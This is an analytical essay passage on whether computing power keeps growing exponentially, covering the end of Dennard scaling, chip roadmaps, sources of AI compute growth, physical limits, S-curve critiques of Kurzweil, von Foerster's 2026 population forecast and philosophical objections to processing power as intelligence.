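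Even at a fixed clock frequency, heat per unit area rises by 41% per generation if all the transistors are working, or almost sixfold after five generations. Chip designers therefore began to raise clock frequencies more slowly and leave parts of the chip idle. Intel's Pentium 4 went from 1.5 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.8 in 2004, but the fastest desktop processors of the early 2020s peaked at around 6. Another twenty years of Dennard scaling at the old pace would have multiplied the 2004 frequency by 32, to more than 120 gigahertz.

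The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without these rules a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually melt. That is right if every transistor switches at full speed. But density kept rising for about fifteen years after the voltage stopped falling, because manufacturers limited clock speeds and changed the transistor itself. Mark Bohr of Intel, quoted by Rambus, lists strained silicon, metal gates and multi-gate transistors among the changes. Moore's law in the strict sense continued after Dennard scaling ended, but shrinking transistors no longer automatically made them faster.

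With the clock nearly fixed, extra transistors help mainly by doing more things at once. How much this speeds up a program depends on how far its work can be divided. If a fraction p of the work can run on n processors at the same time, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If p is 95%, a thousand processors make the program less than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% still runs at the old speed. If p is 99.9%, they make it 500 times faster. Neural networks have a high p because most of their running time goes on multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can work out thousands of the products independently. Graphics processors, or GPUs, suit this work well because drawing an image also involves many small, independent calculations. Anyone forecasting "computing power" now has to specify which programs the forecast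 covers.

### How far the shrinking has gone

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, after a length. While transistors lay flat on the chip, the name had a stable relationship to the length of the gate. Soft Machines traces the names from 1.5 micrometres in 1982 to 90 nanometres (nm) in 2002, a seventeenfold reduction that would allow about eight doublings of density in twenty years. Around 2012 manufacturers stood the channel on its edge, like a fin, with the gate around it. The lengths in the names kept falling but no longer matched the dimensions of the circuit, and Jones now regards them as a marketing device.

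The research centre imec, which develops chip technology with companies including TSMC, Intel and Nvidia, expects a "0.3 nm" node by 2038. Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about 0.24 nm apart, so no working part of a transistor could be that short. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the spacing between gates would shrink from 42 nm at the "0.5 nm" node, due in 2035–2036, to 39 nm at the "0.3 nm" node. The height of a standard cell, the basic block of logic circuitry, would shrink from about 64 nm to 50 nm. Together, these reductions would raise density by 38%, whereas density would nearly triple if the node names were real lengths. At 38% every two to three years, density would double every four to six and a half years.

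To measure density without relying on node names, Jones multiplies the smallest distance between metal wires by the smallest distance between gates. The result is the least area a transistor can occupy. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years up to 2002. The last generations of flat transistors, up to 2009, fell slightly behind that pace, and the fin design then kept the trend going for about another decade. Density levelled off markedly with TSMC's "2 nm" node, which wraps the gate all the way around a stack of tiny wires.

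*Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that a group working on the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the industry's shared technology forecast, expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024. According to Jones, the roadmap's 2023 edition includes one more version of the wrapped gate. Around 2031, manufacturers would start placing the two complementary transistors of a logic gate on top of each other, which roughly doubles density. The roadmap shows no further reduction in dimensions after that, and density would rise only by adding tiers of circuits.

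The 2026 plans look much the same. Tom's Hardware reports that imec expects the spacing between gates to stop shrinking in 2030. Until transistors are stacked, most of the gain would come from shorter cells. Designers measure a cell's height by the number of metal wires that can run across it. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* shows this number falling from 6 at the "2 nm" node to 4.5 at "0.7 nm", and to 3 with stacked transistors. Intel's experiments with stacking have shrunk logic circuits by 30 to 50%, so the same area would hold 1.4 to 2 times as many. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) covers IBM's "0.7 nm" process, which also relies on stacking.

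Stacking fits more transistors over the same area of silicon, so it can keep transistor counts growing as Moore's law describes, but it lacks two advantages of shrinking. Smaller transistors use less energy, whereas adding a second tier of identical transistors doubles the heat that has to escape through the same surface. Shrinking also keeps the number of manufacturing steps roughly the same, while each added tier of logic needs its own steps. To continue the old trend by stacking alone, the number of tiers would have to double every two years, so a chip that started with one tier would have 32 after 10 years and 1,024 after 20 years.

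The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. In Moore's day, fitting more transistors on a wafer barely raised the cost of processing it, but newer nodes need more steps and more expensive equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and each machine costs more than 100 million dollars. If density rises by 38%, as in the last step of imec's plan, a 38% rise in wafer cost cancels the saving. The 2017 roadmap group expected the cost of a given chip to keep falling only until about 2024. Wong, Koch and Chiang (January 2026) wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power consumption and chip cost "have slowed to a crawl", although demand for advanced chips exceeded what the industry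 could make.

### Where the gains in AI chips came from

AI chips improved much faster than transistors did. In his slides *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Bill Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, breaks down the gain for a single chip running a trained neural network. Speed rose from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 in 2024, a gain of about 5,000 times in twelve years.

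The factors multiply, so the fair way to compare them is to count the doublings each one supplies. A factor f supplies log₂(f) doublings, and its share is that number divided by the total number of doublings. The factors below are Dally's.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32 | 5.0 | 41% |
| More work per instruction | 12.5 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 1.6 | 13% |
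| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Larger chip area | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Together | 4,800 | 12.2 | 100% |

The largest gain came from arithmetic on less precise numbers. In 2012 the chips used 32 binary digits (bits) for each number, and the newest can use 4. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision surprisingly well. A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, so halving the number of digits in both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally credits the step from 32 to 8 bits with a factor of 16, which fits this pattern, but the step from 8 to 4 bits with only a further factor of 2.

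Instructions that do more arithmetic are more efficient because they spread a fixed energy overhead over more work. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its numbers takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by the simplest multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same overhead, which Dally puts at 22%. This works only when a program has large blocks of numbers to multiply.

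Skipping zeros doubles the speed if developers can set half of a network's internal numbers to zero in a fixed pattern without harming its results. The last factor of 2 comes from more silicon, because the B200 consists of two chips that work as one, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print.

Improvements in the manufacturing process accounted for about one and a half of the twelve doublings, although the process name went from "28 nm" to "4 nm". An earlier version of the breakdown, in Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), attributes a factor of 2.5 out of 1,000 to manufacturing over the decade to 2022, which is nearly the same share. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the talk, names heat as one of the natural limits that shrinking had reached.

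These figures come from a company that designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, so it has some reason to credit design. The split also understates the contribution of shrinkage in one respect, because the finer process made room for the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. Still, shrinkage would account for at most about six of the twelve doublings, even if density had doubled every two years throughout and performance had risen in proportion.

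The factor of 5,000 also compares different kinds of work: 4-bit multiplications in 2024 and 32-bit ones in 2012. Without the gains from shorter numbers and skipped zeros, the remaining factors in Dally's table multiply to 75, a doubling roughly every two years. A program that cannot use block multiplication would have gained even less.

Packaging also matters because it affects how fast data reaches the processor. Manufacturers now mount several processor and memory chips side by side on one piece of silicon with dense wiring between them. The B200 can read 8 trillion bytes per second from memory and perform 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations in the same time, so it must use each byte for 2,500 operations to run at full speed. Training a model or serving many users at once allows this much reuse. When a language model serves a single user, the chip has to reread most of the model's stored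 numbers for every word or so, which leaves its arithmetic circuits idle most of the time.

Peak speed can therefore overstate or understate useful output. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of findings from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, includes an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

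Buyers care about performance per dollar, which has improved more slowly than speed because chips have become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a gain of 32% a year. The same overview compares two Nvidia flagships, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The H100 cost six times as much but did 17 times as much computation per dollar, so it was about a hundred times as fast. Between these two chips, performance per dollar doubled about every 18 months. Dally's chart gives nearly the same speed ratio when the gain from skipping zeros is excluded, so Epoch's comparison probably includes the gain from the H100's use of shorter numbers. The slower long-run rate is therefore safer to use.

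### Where the growth in AI computing came from

The computation in a training run is a product:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each of the other three factors for leading models since 2018. In a typical year, the speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold.

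Measured in doublings, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Multiplied together, the three trends give 3.6-fold growth a year, while the directly measured growth was 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because developers do not disclose all three numbers for every model. Utilisation seems to have risen by about 10% a year, based on only 22 models. Starting the data in 2017 would raise the share from faster chips to about a third, because chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year from then on.

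Even the 27% overstates what technology contributed, because developers paid more for each faster chip. Price-performance, which takes those higher prices into account, doubled every 2.5 years, or 0.4 doublings a year. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, or about 2.1 doublings. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, and the rest came from developers spending more on each run. Epoch AI similarly attributes most of the 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

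The growth has not slowed in the newest data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models, a doubling every 5.2 months. Spending has also risen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

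The industry's total computing capacity is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Price-performance accounts for 30% of this growth by the same reckoning. For example, shipments of the chips that Broadcom supplies to Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their total computing power doubled. The increase in the number of chips accounts for nearly three quarters of that doubling.

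Better algorithms add to this growth by letting developers reach the same result with less computation. Researchers measure the gain by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation the best method needs to reach it. Halving that amount counts as doubling effective compute, because it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains increase effective compute 11.25-fold a year, which the report rounds down to 10-fold.

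| Source | Factor per year | Factor in ten years | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5 | 58 | 17% |
| More investment | 2.5 | 9,500 | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 59,000 | 45% |
| Together | 11.25 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 100% |

Hardware thus supplies less than a fifth of the growth in effective compute. Its share falls to 12% if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, as Epoch AI finds, or to 13% if algorithms improve sixfold a year, a higher estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite.

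Miniaturisation accounts for only part of hardware's contribution to the growth in effective compute. On Dally's figures, the manufacturing process improved chips threefold in twelve years. This gain is a little under 10% a year, which is about 4% of that growth. Without it, effective compute would grow about 10.3-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. If transistor density still doubled every two years and performance followed it exactly, miniaturisation's share would be 14%. The true share probably lies between 4% and 14%.

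That subtraction assumes the other factors would have grown just as fast without shrinkage, which is doubtful. Companies invest more when each dollar buys more computation, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on large numbers of chips. The shares also cover only growth over roughly the past decade, not what shrinkage contributed to the starting point. Without the earlier decades of Moore's law, there would have been no affordable GPUs to train neural networks on.

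The estimate for algorithms is the least like a measurement of hardware because it depends on the task and the level of performance researchers choose. One method may also be better than another only with large amounts of computation. Genewein and colleagues warn that errors in the separate estimates compound, and they consider the hardware trend perhaps the least uncertain of the three.

If investment stopped growing, the hardware and algorithm gains in the table would still lower the computing cost of a fixed AI task 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to fourfold. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. With the hardware gains alone, it would cost about 17 million dollars, and with only the process gain in Dally's breakdown, about 400 million.

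### What limits each source of growth

Run length is the factor closest to its limit. A developer has to choose its chips and methods near the start of a run, and a long run finishes with old ones. Suppose that the effective computing power available to a new run grows at a continuous rate g, and that the run must end on a certain date. A run of length L has to start L earlier, so the effective computation it completes is proportional to

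L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If computing power and methods together improve 3.8-fold a year, the best length is nine months. If they improve tenfold a year, it is about five months. Epoch AI also puts the economic limit at about nine months, and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Run lengths have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If they stopped growing, training compute would rise about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips more quickly.

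A few developers can also increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole only by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Taking all of it would multiply their combined computing power by three to five. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

Total computing power depends on how much companies spend on chips. Jones argues on Soft Machines that buying more chips is a linear way of adding computing power. That is true for a company that buys the same number every year, but the recent growth was exponential because budgets grew exponentially. Budgets cannot keep growing at the present rate for long. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year from its current 40 billion dollars a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy within six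 years.

Electricity use grows almost as fast as spending, because chips have become more energy-efficient at about the same rate as they have become cheaper. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and Epoch AI finds that the computation done per watt doubles about every 2.7 years. The computing power of newly sold chips grows much faster than that, so their demand for electricity nearly doubles every year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts without counting servers or buildings, about twice the average power use of New York City. If the total draw started at 20 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would reach the world's present electricity generation, about 3,500 gigawatts on average, in seven to eight years. Shortages can appear much earlier, because power stations and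 grid connections take years to build.

A shortage of memory can hold up AI chip production even when buyers have enough money and electricity. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that is their most expensive component. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. TSMC's factories and ASML's machines are also bottlenecks, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers expands. Unlike the limits on voltage, these shortages end when suppliers build more factories, but until then they delay growth and raise prices.

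Improvements in chip design also have limits. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision have already been made. Block instructions have cut overhead to 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic itself, so removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the total. Lower precision and block instructions together supplied 71% of the doublings in Dally's breakdown. Dally still expects a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better handling of zeros, number formats and the movement of data. At the rate of the past twelve years, a gain of that size would take about four years.

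No one knows the corresponding limit for algorithms. Reaching a given level of performance must take some minimum amount of computation, but theory gives no useful estimate of that minimum for the tasks AI developers care about.

Physics does set limits on computing in general, and they are a long way off. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

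k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly like the B200, uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, or about 17 million times as much. The fair comparison is less extreme because every operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the remaining factor is about 17,000. At one doubling of efficiency every 2.7 years, closing that gap would take 38 years. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, though nobody has built a competitive computer from them.

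Seth Lloyd, another physicist, calculated a more distant limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinct state to another. If the entire mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, the computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The B200's speed would have to double about 114 times to reach that limit, which would take almost three centuries at one doubling every 2.5 years. Lloyd's computer would run at hundreds of millions of degrees, far too hot for any silicon chip to survive.

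## Whether exponential trends continue

The physical limits on computing allow many more doublings, but engineers still have to find a way to achieve each one. Forecasts like Kurzweil's assume that engineers will keep finding ways on schedule for decades after the data end.

### The S-curve objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecasting consultant, argues that real growth follows S-curves. According to Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much is left:

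dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

This equation produces the logistic curve, where r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Rabbits in a fenced field stop multiplying when they run out of grass, and a rumour stops spreading when everyone has heard it. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) generalises this and argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve.

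He also objects to the "knee", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which exponential growth starts to look explosive. An exponential curve has no such stage, since it is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis the curve seems to bend, but the position of the bend depends on the chart's scale. If a quantity doubles every two years, about half of its total rise comes in the last two years of the chart, whether the chart ends in 2000 or 2040.

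According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will eventually level off, but expects this to happen too long after the singularity to matter in practice. Modis and Kurzweil therefore disagree about the height of the ceiling, and early data are of very little use in estimating it. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis considers large enough to tell the two curves apart. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is only 1%, far smaller than the scatter in transistor counts.

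The table shows four invented quantities that start at 1 and initially double every two years.

| Ceiling | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 970 |
| 10,000 | 31.9 | 7,660 |
| 100,000 | 32.0 | 24,700 |
| None | 32.0 | 32,800 |

If the measurements scatter by 10%, ten years of data are not enough to tell whether growth will level off at 1,000 or at 100,000. Twenty years after the data end, the curve with the higher ceiling is 25 times as high as the other.

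Modis ran into this problem himself. He fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900, and it stays below 10 billion until 2100. He fitted another to data since the year 0, in steps of 50 years, and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. He puts the uncertainty on that number at up to 75%, but a ceiling 75% lower would still be more than 40 times the highest value on the first curve.

Modis's forecast for chips was too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year, the Poulson, had 3.1 billion, which put his ceiling below 25 billion, but Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. He also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%. He correctly predicted, from data up to 1988, that AIDS would level off at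 about 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s. That forecast probably succeeded because the growth was already slowing when he made the fit.

### One method after another

Kurzweil's main reply is that each method of computing has its own S-curve, and that a new method takes over as the old one levels off. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, tubes to single transistors and transistors to integrated circuits. His curve of computing power per dollar covers all five.

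Five methods give only four changeovers, which is a small sample. If each changeover had a 70% chance of keeping the trend going, four successes in a row would happen about a quarter of the time. The sample is also biased, because people draw such charts for technologies that kept improving. Passenger transport got faster with each change from horses to trains to propeller aircraft to jets. The supersonic Concorde would have been the next step, but airlines retired it in 2003, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

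For the trend to continue, a new method must also be available when the old one reaches its limits. Physicists demonstrated the transistor in 1947, when electronic computers still used tubes, and engineers built the first integrated circuits in the late 1950s, when transistor computers were new. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to follow the flat chip, perhaps with circuits made of carbon nanotubes. No such technology has replaced silicon so far, and stacking silicon transistors provides only some of the benefits of shrinking them. Better chip design has kept the price-performance of AI chips rising, but far more slowly than Kurzweil's formula requires.

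Modis replies that a series of S-curves also has a ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves form one large S-curve. He also claims that the length of each wave shows how far the large curve has progressed, because the waves last longest around its midpoint. When he applied this to Microsoft Windows, Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, so he placed the midpoint there and expected this line of growth to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. The elements had a ceiling because only a limited number of them are stable. Nobody knows of a similar limit on the number of ways to compute, so his argument does not show that the series is near its end.

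### The population forecast for November 2026

A much longer trend than Moore's law has already reached the date at which its formula becomes infinite. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of animal populations, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their fit made growth roughly proportional to the square of the population. This is the hyperbolic equation that Kurzweil considered for knowledge, with an exponent of 2. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the constants they found, which make the population in year t

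N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) interviews the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that von Foerster picked the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The formula fitted the old data to within about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that someone in Napoleon's time could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years. The table compares its predictions with later estimates of the actual population, in billions.

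| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For three decades the forecast looked too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the population fell behind the forecast in about 1993.

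The trend had broken much earlier. In the formula, the annual growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1993. The actual rate peaked at just over 2%. Cohen dates the peak to the early 1960s in the Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, while Johansen and Sornette date it to 1970 in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. By the late 1970s the rate was clearly below the formula's. But the population itself was still above the formula's figure, by about 12% in 1975, and stayed above it until 1993. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change two or three decades late.

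The forecast failed because people began to have fewer children, a change that could not be seen in the 24 estimates. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, sanitation and better food had driven the growth by keeping more children alive, and that parents responded by having smaller families, especially as contraception and city life spread. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

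The forecast is wrong even at the late end of its margin of error. Moving the date of infinite population five and a half years later, with the other constants unchanged, would still give about 33 billion people in November 2026, four times the actual 8.3 billion. The date remained uncertain even with better data. Johansen and Sornette's refit moved it to 2052, give or take ten years, and *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent.

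Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. He changed the formula so that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of going to infinity. The population seems to have passed that peak already, although his figures are slightly lower than the UN's. So adding a ceiling did not make the formula reliable either.

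Von Foerster may never have believed that the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected some form of control to stop the growth, and the 1960 paper discusses ways to lower the birth rate. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds his intentions harder to read. Whatever he believed, the case is a fair test of extrapolation. A formula that fit nearly two thousand years of population growth failed within a few decades, and the growth rate it predicted had begun to go wrong within about fifteen years.

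### What kept Moore's law going

Moore's law lasted because companies kept putting more labour and capital into research. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the progress that a fixed amount of research yields, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The additional research made up for this fall, so transistor numbers kept doubling.

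Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. In these 43 years there were between 21 and 22 doublings, so on average each one took about 14% more research than the one before. If research had stayed constant from some point on, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. If the first took two years, ten doublings would then take about 39 years instead of 20.

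The straight line on the chart therefore reflects a rising research budget as well as the properties of silicon, and the budget could rise only as long as chip sales paid for it. If research productivity kept falling at the same rate, another 43 years at the old pace would require another eighteen-fold increase in the budget.

The law also worked as a target. From the early 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need and when. Suppliers of lenses and chemicals could invest years ahead because they expected chipmakers to stay on schedule, and chipmakers expected to lose sales to rivals if they fell behind. Moore later described his law as something of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

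This helps to explain why progress was so regular. But a target can only coordinate work on things that are physically possible. Chipmakers wanted faster clocks as much after 2004 as before, but they could not stop transistors from leaking current. A self-fulfilling trend can also break down quickly, because suppliers who stop expecting the next generation of chips on time have less reason to invest in it.

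### How forecast errors grow

Moore's law is only one case, but Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected data on each technology's cost and production, fitted six formulas to the data available up to each past year, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next.

The best forecasts came from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A simple exponential fall over time did almost as well. The two are hard to separate because production usually grew exponentially. Their forecasts differ once a market stops growing, because Wright's law then implies that costs fall more slowly and the simple exponential does not. The exponential therefore did well partly because markets were expanding.

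Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation s, and the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the typical error in the logarithm h years ahead is

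s × √(h + h²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which does not cancel, so it dominates in long-range forecasts. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which makes the forecast errors larger. They tested the model on past data for 53 technologies, and it predicted the spread of forecast errors well.

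Suppose s is 0.2, meaning shocks of about 20% a year, and the forecaster has 30 years of data. The typical error is a factor of 2.1 after 10 years, 4.7 after 30 years and 10 after 50 years. If computing power doubles every two years, an error of a factor of 4.7 shifts the date at which it reaches a given level by only four and a half years. This supports Kurzweil's view that exponential trends can be surprisingly predictable.

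However, the model assumes that the true trend never changes, so its error margins don't account for a break like the end of Dennard scaling. The sample also favours improvement, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. Their results justify extrapolating over a decade or two with a stated margin of error. They give much weaker support to a forecast for 2049 based on data that end around 2000, and no support to the assumption that growth will speed up.

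### The dispute over milestone charts

Kurzweil supports his law of accelerating returns with a second kind of chart, which covers far more than computing. It plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, on logarithmic axes that show how long ago each event happened and how long it took until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, says Kurzweil found this acceleration in most kinds of information-driven innovation.

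Critics objected that Kurzweil had chosen the events to fit the trend. Even an honest list would probably favour recent events, because people remember them in more detail. If a historian names one event each from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, the gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which makes a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in 1500 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. Kelly made this point against the singularity, arguing that the present always looks like the turning point on such a plot.

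To answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted together fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia, a natural history museum and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists scatter around the same line, which makes such selection unlikely. But the people who compiled them all lived at about the same time, and their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias towards recent events.

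Modis had collected the fifteen lists for his own research, and he says that only twelve were independent. One list contained his own guesses, and he had supplied the dates for another. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Modis admits that fading memory alone could explain the pattern.

He nevertheless used the data to compare an exponential with an S-curve. He defined the change that each milestone brought as its importance divided by the time to the next one. Because he assumed that all the milestones were equally important, this measure of change depended only on the gaps between them. In the exponential fit, each gap is a little under half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. This fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change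 less than a year later. The S-curve fit put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078.

In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared, and he takes this as evidence for the S-curve. The exponential fit has certainly failed, since the infinite change it predicted did not arrive. The evidence for the S-curve is weaker, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who considered the rise of deep learning in the 2010s as important as the internet would find a milestone about when the exponential fit predicted one.

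## Whether processing power is enough for intelligence

Even if computing power keeps growing exponentially, a forecaster still has to explain how more of it produces intelligence. Many critics object that a faster computer only runs the same programs faster. Kurzweil grants that better software is needed too. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he expected that software around 2030, ten years after the hardware. The main dispute is whether software progress can be predicted in this way.

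### Objections to raw processing power

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that speed achieves much by itself. When the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked scientists and technologists about the singularity in 2008, he replied that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He does not object to the idea of a thinking machine, and in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) he endorses Thomas Hobbes's view that reasoning is a form of calculation. But in *Steven Pinker*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that size alone would not give a neural network structure and knowledge.

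Gordon Moore told IEEE Spectrum that he was a sceptic too, though he did not know why. He said evolution had given people hands as well as intellect, and he could not see machines matching the human body even if they surpassed humans intellectually. So he left open whether computing power could produce intellect, and his expertise in chips does not make his doubts about the body more credible.

The philosopher John Searle raised an objection about understanding in his 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the New York Review of Books. He returned to his best-known thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to assemble answers that a native speaker would accept. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle argues that a computer running a program is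 in the same position, however fast it is. Searle allowed that engineers might one day build a device with the same causal powers as a brain, but he held that simulating those powers is different from having them.

Kurzweil complains that Searle assumes his conclusion. Elsewhere he argues that no single neuron understands Chinese either, although the whole brain can. The disagreement matters little for a forecast of what machines will do. If Searle is right, a machine could design chips and prove theorems just as well without understanding anything.

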